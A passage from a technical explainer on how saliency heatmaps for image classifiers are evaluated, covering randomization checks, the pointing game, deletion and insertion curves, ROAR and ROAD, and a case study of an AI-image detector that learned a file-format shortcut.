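These objections help explain why guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient methods in the weight check, but clearly better when Binder and colleagues covered the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output. They recommend using the weight check only to test whether scrambling the weights changes the heatmap at all.

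### Repairs to the weight check

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), by a group that overlaps with Binder's, proposed two new versions of the test. One scrambles the network from the bottom up and averages the heatmaps of about 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing them. With less noise in the maps, the gradient methods looked much less sensitive to the weights, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

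The other version does not compare the maps with each other. It measures how disordered each map is, using the entropy $\xi$ of its values, and calculates the relative increase after all the weights have been scrambled:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{map after}) - \xi(\text{map before})}{\xi(\text{map before})}$$

The reasoning is that a random network has more disordered outputs, and a faithful heatmap should reflect this. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the original order. Random maps should always have come last, but in some settings they narrowly beat Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input. No method was best in every setting, and every method tested passed the yes-or-no test of whether its maps changed at all.

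The answer can depend on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a kind of map that seemed to fail by one measure but not by another. After full scrambling, it kept a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. A user looking at the hottest region would therefore have seen it move. The cosine similarity stayed high because the map was smooth and had no negative values, and any two maps like that have a high cosine similarity.

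The order of scrambling also matters for a result in *FedXCrop* (2026), which applies the weight check to a leaf-disease classifier using 40 pictures. The table gives the rank correlation with the original maps.

| Scrambled part | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classification layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| That layer and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

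The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that its map largely reflects simple image structure. The first two rows support this only weakly, because most of the network was still intact, so even a faithful map could have stayed similar. After full scrambling, SmoothGrad retained only slightly more of its original order than Grad-CAM did.

### Object detectors

A judge that draws boxes around defects is an object detector, a model that locates objects and names them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both on three detectors. The outcome depended more on the detector than on the attribution method. With random weights, the maps for EfficientDet-D0 turned to noise, those for SSD resembled edge drawings, and those for Faster R-CNN showed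 a checkerboard pattern that was most persistent with guided backpropagation.

EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation discards nothing and becomes the plain gradient. The method could therefore pass here after failing on classifiers, without having improved. The checkerboard pattern repeats, so SSIM stayed high even when the pattern's center moved. The study used only 15 detections and relied heavily on visual scoring. It also reports the weight check inconsistently. Every method passes according to the results section, but only EfficientDet-D0 passes according to the conclusion. In the label check, which used sonar images of marine debris, all the maps changed, but for some objects only in intensity and texture.

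### A mirrored heatmap also passes

An attribution method could find exactly the regions a judge used and then, because of a programming error, flip every heatmap from left to right. The hand at the right of the train window would appear as a mark on the left. The rank correlation between the maps made before and after scrambling the judge's weights would be the same as for the correct maps, because both maps in each comparison are flipped. It would also be the same if the method reversed the order of importance, marking the least important regions as the hottest.

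Passing both checks therefore shows that the heatmap depends on the judge, but not that it marks the region responsible for the verdict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient. For example, Grad-CAM passed both but put heat in the disconnected strip.

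## The pointing game and what it measures

A heatmap flipped from left to right passes both randomization checks, but it fails when someone compares it with the place where the evidence should be. To make this comparison on thousands of pictures, researchers have people outline the objects in advance and then measure whether each heatmap marks the outlined area. The result is called a localization score, and the pointing game is one of the most widely used.

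### Hits and misses

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the game to compare how well attribution methods find objects in crowded scenes. They gave each method a trained classifier, a photograph and the name of something in it, such as "dog". The method computed a heatmap for that label, and the researchers took the single hottest point. It counted as a hit if it lay on any of the dogs that people had annotated, and as a miss otherwise. For each kind of object,

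$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

and the overall score is the average across kinds. A point up to 15 pixels outside the annotation still counted as a hit, because one of the methods produced maps only 7 cells wide.

Since only the hottest point matters, a map can score a hit without covering the object. The label comes from the annotations, so a method can also score a hit on a picture that the classifier gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the game compares the "spatial selectiveness" of the maps, which is a weaker claim than saying that a hit explains a classification.

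### What a pointer scores without the model

Zhang and colleagues also tested a pointer that always chose the center of the picture. The table gives its accuracy on two standard photograph collections and the accuracy of two methods, both applied to the network GoogleNet. In the difficult pictures, the named objects fill less than a quarter of the frame and there is at least one other kind of object.

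| Pointer | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image center | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| Plain gradient | 79.3% | 61.4% | 42.6% | 36.3% |
| Their own best method | 85.1% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 48.3% |

Always pointing to the center of the image scores 69.5% without a classifier, which makes the gradient's 79.3% less impressive. On a different network, a method called layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1%, slightly worse than pointing to the center.

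A pointer that picks a pixel at random hits the object with a probability equal to the share of the frame that the object fills, so it should hit an object that fills half the frame about half the time. The tolerance margin raises this rate. In a picture 224 pixels square, a square object that fills half the area is about 158 pixels wide. Adding 15 pixels on every side widens the target to 188 pixels and raises the random pointer's accuracy to roughly 70%.

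One way to correct for this is to ask how much of the gap between the baseline $c$ and a perfect score the method's accuracy $a$ closes:

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

A method that scores 60% where guessing scores 50% has closed only a fifth of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. On all the VOC pictures, the plain gradient closes 32% of the gap between the center pointer and a perfect score, and the best method closes 51%.

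Small targets are much harder to hit by guessing. If the hand in the train-window picture is 30 pixels wide, it fills 1.8% of a frame of the same size, or 7.2% with the margin, so a hit there would be much better evidence that the map contains information about the hand. A hit on the face in a passport photo would be almost no evidence, because the face is large and central. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares every heatmap with random noise, a centered blob and an edge drawing, none of which depends on the judge.

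A method can also gain accuracy from processing that has little to do with the classifier. The method in *Ablation Path Saliency* (Sagemüller and Verdier, 2022) searches for a way to erase a picture gradually while the classifier keeps its answer. Smoothing tended to push the hottest point to the border of the picture. Suppressing heat near the borders raised one version's accuracy from 52.4% to 76.4% on 100 VOC pictures. This removed an artifact, but it also steered the pointer toward the middle, where photographers tend to put things.

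### Counting all the heat

The energy-based pointing game replaces the hottest point with the whole map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, add up the heat inside the object's box $B$ and divide it by all the heat in the picture:

$$\text{energy score} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the heat at position $(i,j)$. A map with one very hot pixel on the hand and a warm glow across the sky would win the original game but score badly here. Relevance mass accuracy is essentially the same ratio, often computed with the object's exact outline instead of a box. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, recommends the energy-based score as more fine-grained than the original.

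A method can score quite differently on the two versions. RISE, the random-covering method from the wafer study, scores above 86% in published pointing-game results on VOC, close to Grad-CAM's 90%. In the energy-based test of Wang and colleagues, on 500 photographs from another collection, RISE came last of eight methods with 36.3%, behind Grad-CAM with 48.1% and their own Score-CAM with 63.7%. The pictures and networks differ between the tests, but RISE also spreads its heat widely, because a background pixel gets credit whenever it is visible at the same time as the object.

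Energy scores need a baseline too. A map with equal heat everywhere gets a score equal to the share of the frame that the box fills. Wang and colleagues excluded only pictures where the object filled more than half the frame, so that share could still be considerable. Their comparison does not include a uniform map, so it is hard to tell how much of RISE's 36.3% reflects the classifier.

### The assumption about what the model uses

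Every version of the game treats the annotated object as the right answer, but a heatmap is supposed to show what the model used, which may be elsewhere in the image. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove. A correct heatmap would mark the hitter and the glove, and the pointing game would count it as a miss.

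The same thing can happen with the judge of the train-window picture. If people have annotated the six-fingered hand as the flaw, there are four possible cases:

| What lowered the judge's score | Hottest point | Result | Does the map show what lowered the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand | The hand | Hit | Yes |
| The hand | The sky | Miss | No |
| The sky | The sky | Miss | Yes |
| The sky | The hand | Hit | No |

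The game gives the right result if the judge used the hand, but if it used the sky, the false map scores well and the true one scores badly. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes both errors and therefore reports localization separately from tests that remove parts of the picture.

This is a serious problem for developers looking for wrong cues, because a map that marked the snow behind the wolf would fail the pointing game even if the model relied on the snow. Kim and colleagues add that high accuracy on test pictures does not rule out reliance on a misleading cue, since those pictures may contain the same cue. A localization score therefore depends on both how well the map represents the model and how closely the model's reasoning matches what people expect.

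The paper that introduced the game contains examples of both attitudes. For a classifier trained on tags from stock photographs, the map for "father" was hottest on a child, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a clue that the classifier associates fathers with children. But when the map for a sink was hottest on the faucet, they listed it as a typical failure. They explained that faucets and sinks often appear together, which is a good reason to think the network used the faucet.

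### The defense of the game

Some researchers accept the objection and use the game anyway. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, observe that a classifier might rely on a microwave to recognize a fridge, and that the game would penalize a method for showing this. They still consider the game "at least a reasonable proxy, given a well trained model". Sagemüller and Verdier suggest that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that the classifier uses something unexpected. But they also argue that existing methods could hardly achieve such high scores unless classifiers based their decisions largely on the objects themselves.

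This argument has some merit. In their own test on 1,000 VOC pictures, Grad-CAM scored 80.4% on the difficult ones, while the center pointer scored 41.9%. The difficult pictures contain several kinds of objects, and nobody gave Grad-CAM the objects' positions. To score that well, it must have extracted the network's information about where each kind of object was.

However, a network can contain information about an object's position without using that object for its score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues created a disconnected strip, where nothing could affect the output, and Grad-CAM still highlighted objects there. The pointing game would have counted a peak on one of those objects as a hit, because it accepts a point on any object of the right kind.

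Cooper and colleagues compared nine methods on the COCO photographs by pointing accuracy, deletion and insertion, which offers a rough test of the proxy. Deletion, which Jia and colleagues applied to their wafer maps, removes pixels from the hottest down. Insertion reveals the pixels in the same order, and a good map makes the model's confidence rise quickly. If pointing accuracy were a good substitute for deletion and insertion, all three measures should rank the methods in a similar order.

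Across the nine methods, pointing accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.6 with insertion and about −0.1 with deletion. Guided backpropagation, for example, did worse than Grad-CAM in the pointing game (42.1% against 57.3%) but slightly better on deletion (0.39 against 0.41, where lower is better). Nine methods is a very small sample, many of the differences are tiny, and deletion and insertion have their own problems. Still, these figures give little support to using the pointing game as a proxy for faithfulness.

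### Pictures with known evidence

The objection doesn't apply if researchers know what the model uses. Kim and colleagues arranged this by training networks on artificial pictures, 64 pixels square, with white objects placed randomly on a black background. A picture could contain the letter A or B, a large box, a small box, or any combination of these. They chose a rule that determined the label and trained a network on all the combinations the rule covered. To verify that it had learned the rule, they tested it on new pictures that differed in only one object.

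Two of the seven rules were simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five involved several objects. Under one, the large box determined the answer if the small box was present; otherwise, the letter did. A real judge might similarly penalize a sixth finger only in pictures that look like photographs.

A method succeeded on a combination of objects if more than half of its heat was on the relevant ones. Under the simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, though the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Even under these rules, adding an irrelevant object drew heat to it. Under the complex rules, every method put less heat on the relevant objects. Integrated gradients only just reached half on average, and it highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed. With one exception, no method succeeded on all the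 combinations for any complex rule. A developer who did not already know the rule could not have worked it out from the maps.

The black background probably inflates the scores of integrated gradients, which cannot highlight black pixels. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with photographs of baseball stadiums, performance dropped, and in the worst cases every method scored far below half, even for the simple rules. They regard their results on plain backgrounds as a rough upper limit on what to expect from real pictures.

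*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) kept real photographs but controlled which of them could affect the classifier's score. It started from the grid pointing game, an existing variant that arranges $n \times n$ photographs of different things into one large picture. The method has to explain the classifier's score for one of them, and its result is the share of positive heat that falls in the correct cell. An even map gets exactly $1/n^2$, or 25% for a 2 by 2 grid, and pointing at the center gives no advantage. Background within the correct photograph counts as correct, so a method is no longer penalized for highlighting the water when the classifier uses it to recognize boats.

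But the network still processes the whole grid. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the score for the first breed, and heat on it would then be correct. Rao and colleagues ruled this out by passing each photograph through the network separately and giving each its own final classification step. They also put two photographs of the same kind of object in opposite corners. When a method explains the score for the top left photograph, any heat on the bottom right one is wrong, however similar the two look, because the bottom right photograph cannot affect that score.

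Grad-CAM marked both because, as in the disconnected strip, it averages the gradients over all positions. The plain gradient and integrated gradients were almost perfect because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Yet on the ordinary grid, the same methods' pixel-level maps put nearly as much positive heat outside the correct photograph as inside it, so avoiding impossible locations is not enough to make a map informative. Rao and colleagues note that their test cannot evaluate the heat within the correct photograph, because nobody knows which parts of it the network used.

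Rao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's usual advantage comes partly from being applied near the end of the network instead of at the pixels. When they applied integrated gradients at the last layer too, the two methods located the correct photograph about equally well. Blurring the pixel-level map from integrated gradients also raised its score to Grad-CAM's level on the ordinary grid. The blur added no information about the network, so a method's localization score depends heavily on how coarse its map is.

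### Better pointing after retraining

Some developers change how they train a model in order to get better heatmaps, then report a higher localization score as evidence that they succeeded. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues examined one such case in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026). They trained networks to distinguish meningiomas, gliomas and pituitary tumors, using 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumors in these slices.

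One network had ordinary training, and the other had an additional objective called contrastive Grad-CAM consistency. Under this objective, if a scan is flipped or cropped, its Grad-CAM map should change in the same way. The new map should also resemble the correspondingly transformed map of the original scan more than it resembles the maps of other scans. Training did not use the tumor outlines. Akter and colleagues repeated the comparison with five different divisions of the patients and averaged the results.

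| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 93.63% | 94.87% | Higher |
| Pointing accuracy | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Region removal works like deletion, but it divides the scan into 70 patches of similar pixels and removes whole patches. The heat moved toward the tumors for all three types. But insertion improved, deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same, so the results didn't consistently show that the new maps better identified what the network used.

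Insertion and deletion also changed little, by 0.05 each, while the standard deviation across the five divisions was about 0.07. Akter and colleagues used a single random seed and do not draw statistical conclusions. The results therefore don't show that faithfulness stayed the same. They show only that the much clearer gain in localization is not evidence that faithfulness improved. The second network may even have come to rely more on the tumors, in which case its heatmaps should have moved. A pointing score cannot distinguish such a change in the network from a change in the heatmaps alone.

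The pituitary tumors are the most puzzling case. After ordinary training, the hottest point was on the tumor in only 7.13% of the slices, although the network classified 94.87% of them correctly. Yet these maps had by far the best scores of the three tumor types on deletion (0.07) and region removal (0.91). The network might have recognized pituitary tumors by something outside the tumor, and the maps might have correctly pointed to it. This would not be surprising, since earlier research had predicted the tumor type in this dataset from other information, including the anatomy visible in the slice.

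But the insertion score for pituitary tumors was poor (0.43), so the network's confidence in that answer may have been low whenever much of the scan was missing, regardless of which part. Meningiomas had the opposite pattern, with high confidence on both insertion (0.96) and deletion (0.69), as though the network tended to answer "meningioma" for any damaged scan. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know whether the network used evidence outside the tumors.

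### The right region with the wrong answer

A high localization score can seem especially convincing when the model points more accurately than it answers. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answers questions about X-rays and drafts radiology reports. They mapped the regions that contributed to its answers and counted a hit when the marked region fell within the area annotators had boxed for the finding.

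| X-rays | Correct answers | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Chest (MS-CXR) | 61.2% | 90.2% |
| Bone fractures (FracAtlas) | 90.2% | 78.7% |

Mall and colleagues conclude from the chest X-rays that the model "looks in the right place" even when its answer is wrong. They take this as evidence of "genuine visual grounding rather than post-hoc rationalisation".

The totals do support part of this. The model got 38.8% of the chest answers wrong, but the map missed in only 9.8% of cases. Even if every miss came with a wrong answer, the map would still have marked the correct region for about three quarters of the wrong answers, or 29% of all cases.

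It doesn't follow that the model based its answer on that region. It may have used the right part of the X-ray and misinterpreted it, as Mall and colleagues suppose. But a map unrelated to the answer could also be right 90% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. Ruling out rationalization requires showing that the location and the answer are connected, and a large gap between their success rates doesn't show that.

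Mall and colleagues also do not compare the 90.2% hit rate with a baseline, such as pointing to the center of the image, pointing at random or pointing to the usual position of each finding. Chest X-rays are highly standardized, with the heart and lungs in nearly the same place every time. Using the same map for every X-ray with a given finding, such as an enlarged heart, might therefore score well. Mall and colleagues report that their maps change with the question, highlighting different areas for a collapsed lung than for broken ribs. This is desirable, but a map could change in the same way by responding only to the words of the question.

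The fracture results don't fit well with Mall and colleagues' comparison of the map's misses to search errors, in which a radiologist never looks at the relevant spot. A radiologist who overlooks the fracture should usually get the answer wrong. But the map missed the fracture in 21.3% of cases, while the model answered only 9.8% incorrectly, so it answered correctly in more than half of the cases the map missed. Either the model could answer correctly without the fracture, perhaps from other signs of injury or by guessing, or it used the fracture and the map failed to show it.

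Mall and colleagues also report a more direct test. They identified patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to findings such as an enlarged heart, then added or subtracted these patterns while the model processed an X-ray. In every case they tried, subtracting a pattern made the model less likely to name the finding. This is good evidence that the patterns influence the model's answers, but it doesn't show which part of the X-ray produced those answers. To show that, someone would have to cover the boxed region, ask the same question again and check whether the answer changes more than when they cover another region of the same size.

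## Whether removing the region changes the verdict

Occlusion means covering part of a picture and scoring it again. If a gray box over the woman's hand raises the train-window picture's score from 4 to 8 out of 10, the low score apparently depended on the hand. Zeiler and Fergus made heatmaps by covering one patch after another, but occlusion can also test a heatmap from another method.

### Deletion and insertion curves

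*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the two most popular tests of this kind, deletion and insertion, to avoid the need for human annotations. The deletion test turns pixels a constant gray, starting with the hottest. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. Both tests measure the area under the curve of the model's score, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

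Both tests use only the order in which a heatmap ranks the pixels. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that a heatmap can look very different without any change in that order. One map might have a single bright spot on the hand and another a nearly even glow. If they rank the pixels the same way, they get the same result, although a user would read them differently.

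### When either of two flaws is enough

Suppose a judge divides the train-window picture into four regions, gives each a defect value, and uses the highest value as its score. It rejects any picture that scores above 0.5. The six-fingered hand and the train's garbled destination sign each get 0.9, while the sky and the window frame each get 0.1. A covered region counts as 0.

| Region | Defect value | Score without this region | Score with only this region |
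|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sky | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Window frame | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Removing any one region leaves the score at 0.9. An occlusion map that covers one region at a time would therefore be blank, even though the judge gave two regions high defect values. Removing both the hand and the sign lowers the score to 0.1, and the judge accepts the picture.

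A region is necessary if removing it changes the verdict, and sufficient if it yields the same verdict when everything else is removed. The hand and the sign are each sufficient but not necessary. Together they are sufficient and necessary. Kelly and Chockler (2025) define these terms formally in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* and also require the region to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would do. They call a region complete if it is both sufficient and necessary.

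Marking only the hand would give the user one adequate reason for the rejection. But a user who fixed only the hand would get a second rejection because of the sign. To get the picture accepted, the user needs to know the necessary region, which includes both flaws.

The deletion and insertion tests also give different results for the two flaws. The table shows the average score over each test, which approximates the area under the curve. For simplicity, insertion starts from a blank picture.

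| Order of regions, hottest first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, sign, sky, frame | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Hand, sky, sign, frame | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Sky, frame, hand, sign | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Insertion gives the same result for a map that ranks both flaws first and a map that ranks the sky ahead of the sign, because the hand alone already produces the full score. Deletion, however, penalizes the second map.

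RISE avoids the blank map by covering several regions at once. It gives each region the average score of the pictures in which that region is visible. If each region is visible half the time, the hand and the sign get 0.9, and the sky and the frame get 0.7. The sky's 0.7 comes almost entirely from the hand and the sign, since at least one of them is visible in three quarters of the pictures.

### Sufficient regions in real photographs

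Real classifiers can also have more than one sufficient region. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of a classifier's original confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, were enough. In a photograph of a goldfinch, the classifier could confidently identify the bird as a "goldfinch" from any one of three different regions without the other two.

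It is unclear how common such cases are. The widest search by Shitole and colleagues found an average of 1.87 separate regions per photograph, which is hard to reconcile with their breakdown of only one region for 79% of the photographs and two for 15%. The search also skipped many combinations of patches, so it could have missed some regions.

In the four-region example, uncovering more of a rejected picture never reverses the rejection. Kelly and Chockler call a classifier with this property monotonic and prove that every sufficient region then overlaps every necessary one. If two such regions didn't overlap, removing the necessary region would leave the sufficient one intact, so the verdict would have to both change and stay the same.

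Real image classifiers are not monotonic. Kelly and Chockler found that a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug was sufficient for the label "ladybug". Revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the label to a young newt, and revealing the whole photograph changed it back. A region that is sufficient when everything else is black may therefore not be sufficient when part of the surroundings is visible.

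A region can also be barely sufficient. One network labeled a whole photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. With only the sufficient region, its confidence was 0.04, just enough to keep "washbasin" ahead of the other labels. The sufficient regions that Kelly and Chockler's search method found covered about 4% of the picture on average, but reproducing the original confidence took about 53%. A small region may therefore account for the label but not for the network's confidence in it.

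### Pictures unlike anything the judge has seen

All these tests show the judge a damaged picture. A judge trained on whole pictures has probably never seen a gray rectangle where a hand should be. If its score changes, the cause could be the missing hand or the rectangle. A judge that is meant to detect defects might treat the rectangle as a new defect and lower the score, even though the rectangle covers a real flaw.

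Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced 90% of the pixels in each test photograph, chosen at random, with the average color. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not learned to handle such pictures.

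The fill can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored pixels happen to form an oval on a blank gray canvas, a classifier may answer "balloon". For insertion, they therefore used a blurred picture, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they kept the constant gray because a good classifier can often guess the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

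*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 fills for the removed region, including constant colors, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels, using more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed with the fill, so a researcher could make a favorite method look better by choosing a fill that suits it.

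They proved that this can happen even with a judge that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 3. Setting them to zero changes the score by 0.9 and 0.3, so the first pixel matters more. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the score by an average of 0.5 and 1.5, so the second matters more. The zero fill favors methods such as integrated gradients, which use the pixel's value as well as its weight, while the noise favors the plain gradient, which uses only the weight. Both rankings are correct, because blackening a pixel and brightening it are different changes.

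The insertion test ranked the methods more consistently, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. Insertion starts with a picture that contains only the fill, and about 80% of its score accumulates while the picture is still far from anything in the training data. The test may therefore mostly reward heatmaps that quickly make the picture look normal.

An ideal fill would remove the evidence and still leave a normal picture. Picard and colleagues found that the existing fills that removed more evidence also produced stranger pictures. Image generators can paint realistic replacements, but these can restore the evidence. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow, a correct heatmap marks the snow and the deletion test removes it. The generator then fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. The classifier's score stays high, so the test counts the correct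 heatmap as wrong.

Picard and colleagues propose a separate fill for each model, an image computed to produce no activity in the layer just before the output. This fill offered a better compromise than the other fills. But the computation may not find the best such image, and most published results use simpler fills.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a test they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a heatmap for every training and test picture and replaced the hottest 10% to 90% of pixels with the average color. They then trained a new network from scratch on the damaged training pictures and measured its accuracy on the damaged test pictures. Since the new network had learned from pictures with the same fill, a large drop in accuracy suggested that the missing pixels had contained useful information. They trained five networks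 for each setting to even out chance differences.

An artificial example shows why retraining helps. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative, and removed the uninformative ones first, the worst possible order for a ranking by importance. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if those inputs were informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the informative inputs began to be removed.

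In ROAR tests on three large photograph collections, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than ranking pixels at random. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of the picture did much better.

However, ROAR replaces the judge it is supposed to test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network is a different model and can switch to redundant evidence. If every flawed picture in the training data had both a bad hand and a garbled sign, a judge retrained without the hands could learn to reject the same pictures by their signs. Its accuracy would not fall, even if the original judge had used only the hands. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more a test of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset. ROAR cannot show whether the hand lowered the score of one particular picture.

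The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label. If a heatmap follows a bird's outline, removing the hottest pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognize. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) trained a network on the shapes of the holes alone and found that they contained almost as much information about the label as the damaged photographs did. The paper proposes ROAD, a variant of the test that estimates missing pixels from their neighbors and adds noise to make the holes harder to recognize.

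Both ROAR and ROAD favor blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heatmaps without using the network or the pictures. This cannot add any information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some of the improvements were small. This is probably because one large hole destroys more of a picture than scattered missing pixels. When Song and colleagues removed half the pixels of bird photographs at random, the retrained network still reached 70.99% accuracy, compared with 28.15% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area.

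They also constructed an extreme case with two inputs, where the label depends only on the first. The original heatmap correctly marks whichever input the model uses. A processing step then changes every map to mark the first input. The new maps contain no information about the model, but they get a better ROAR result because removing the first input always removes the information that determines the label.

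In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on six kinds of networks and four datasets, and found that the rankings differed greatly with the network, the dataset and the test. ROAD did no better than simple baselines when they extended it to a wider range of networks and datasets. Removal tests are still common practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), for example, recommends insertion and deletion or ROAR for checking RISE maps of tissue images.

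### Forged refund photographs and the file-format shortcut

Kuturin and colleagues built a detector of AI-generated photographs and asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for its verdicts. Online marketplaces approve refunds based on photographs that customers attach to reviews, and image generators have made such photographs easy to forge. Customers may want to appeal if the detector rejects their photographs.

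They collected 169,751 real review photographs and made 16,776 synthetic ones with ten image generators. No product appeared in both the training and the test data. The strongest detector scored 0.9999 on the test photographs in PR-AUC, a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.09.

The real photographs were WebP files and the synthetic ones were JPEG files. When Kuturin and colleagues converted the synthetic test photographs to WebP, the detector's score fell to 0.7254. The same conversion changed the scores of five public detectors by at most 0.07, so damage to the photographs does not explain the drop. The detector had mostly learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data but is not what the detector is supposed to detect.

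A heatmap is poorly suited to revealing this shortcut because compression leaves traces across the whole photograph. The map would still have been hottest somewhere, perhaps on a suspicious-looking object, and a moderator could have accepted that as the reason for the verdict. Kuturin and colleagues exposed the shortcut by changing the photograph's file format but not its content.

The researchers first tried converting only the synthetic training photographs to WebP. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on test photographs prepared in the same way, but it caught only 24.7% of the synthetic photographs in their original format. It had apparently learned to recognize traces of the conversion. The researchers then put real and synthetic photographs through the same final conversion, which worked much better. The detector they selected scored 0.892 on files in their original formats.

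Even the selected detector responds to how a file was saved. When researchers saved each photograph in eight ways, the verdict on 33.0% of the photographs varied between versions. A customer whose genuine photograph was among them would learn little from a highlighted region.

### Which heatmaps beat a random map

Kuturin and colleagues accept a heatmap as an explanation only if deleting the region it highlights changes the detector's score more than deleting the region highlighted by the best of three control maps (noise, center and edges). The 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely above zero. The strongest control was the noise map in the deletion test and the center or edge map in the localization tests.

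They compared 18 maps, including the three controls, on 200 real photographs in which an image tool had inserted or repainted something and on 60 fully generated photographs. For each map, they removed more and more of the picture by blurring it, averaged the drop in the score, and subtracted the result for the random map.

With the selected detector, 12 of the other 17 maps beat the random map on the edited photographs, and 8 beat it on the generated ones. The table shows some of the results. Attention rollout traces attention through the layers of a transformer. The region ensemble, the researchers' own method, combines three maps and fits the result to areas of similar pixels.

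| Map | Advantage over random, edited | Advantage over random, generated | Pointing game, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 | 0.106 | 0.800 (5 photographs) |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.440 |
| LayerCAM | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.080 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.098 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.205 |
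| Center | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.560 |
| Edges | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.650 |

The first four maps beat the random map on both samples, while the three Grad-CAM variants beat it on neither. On the edited photographs, the only other maps that failed were the center and edge maps, which are not attribution methods.

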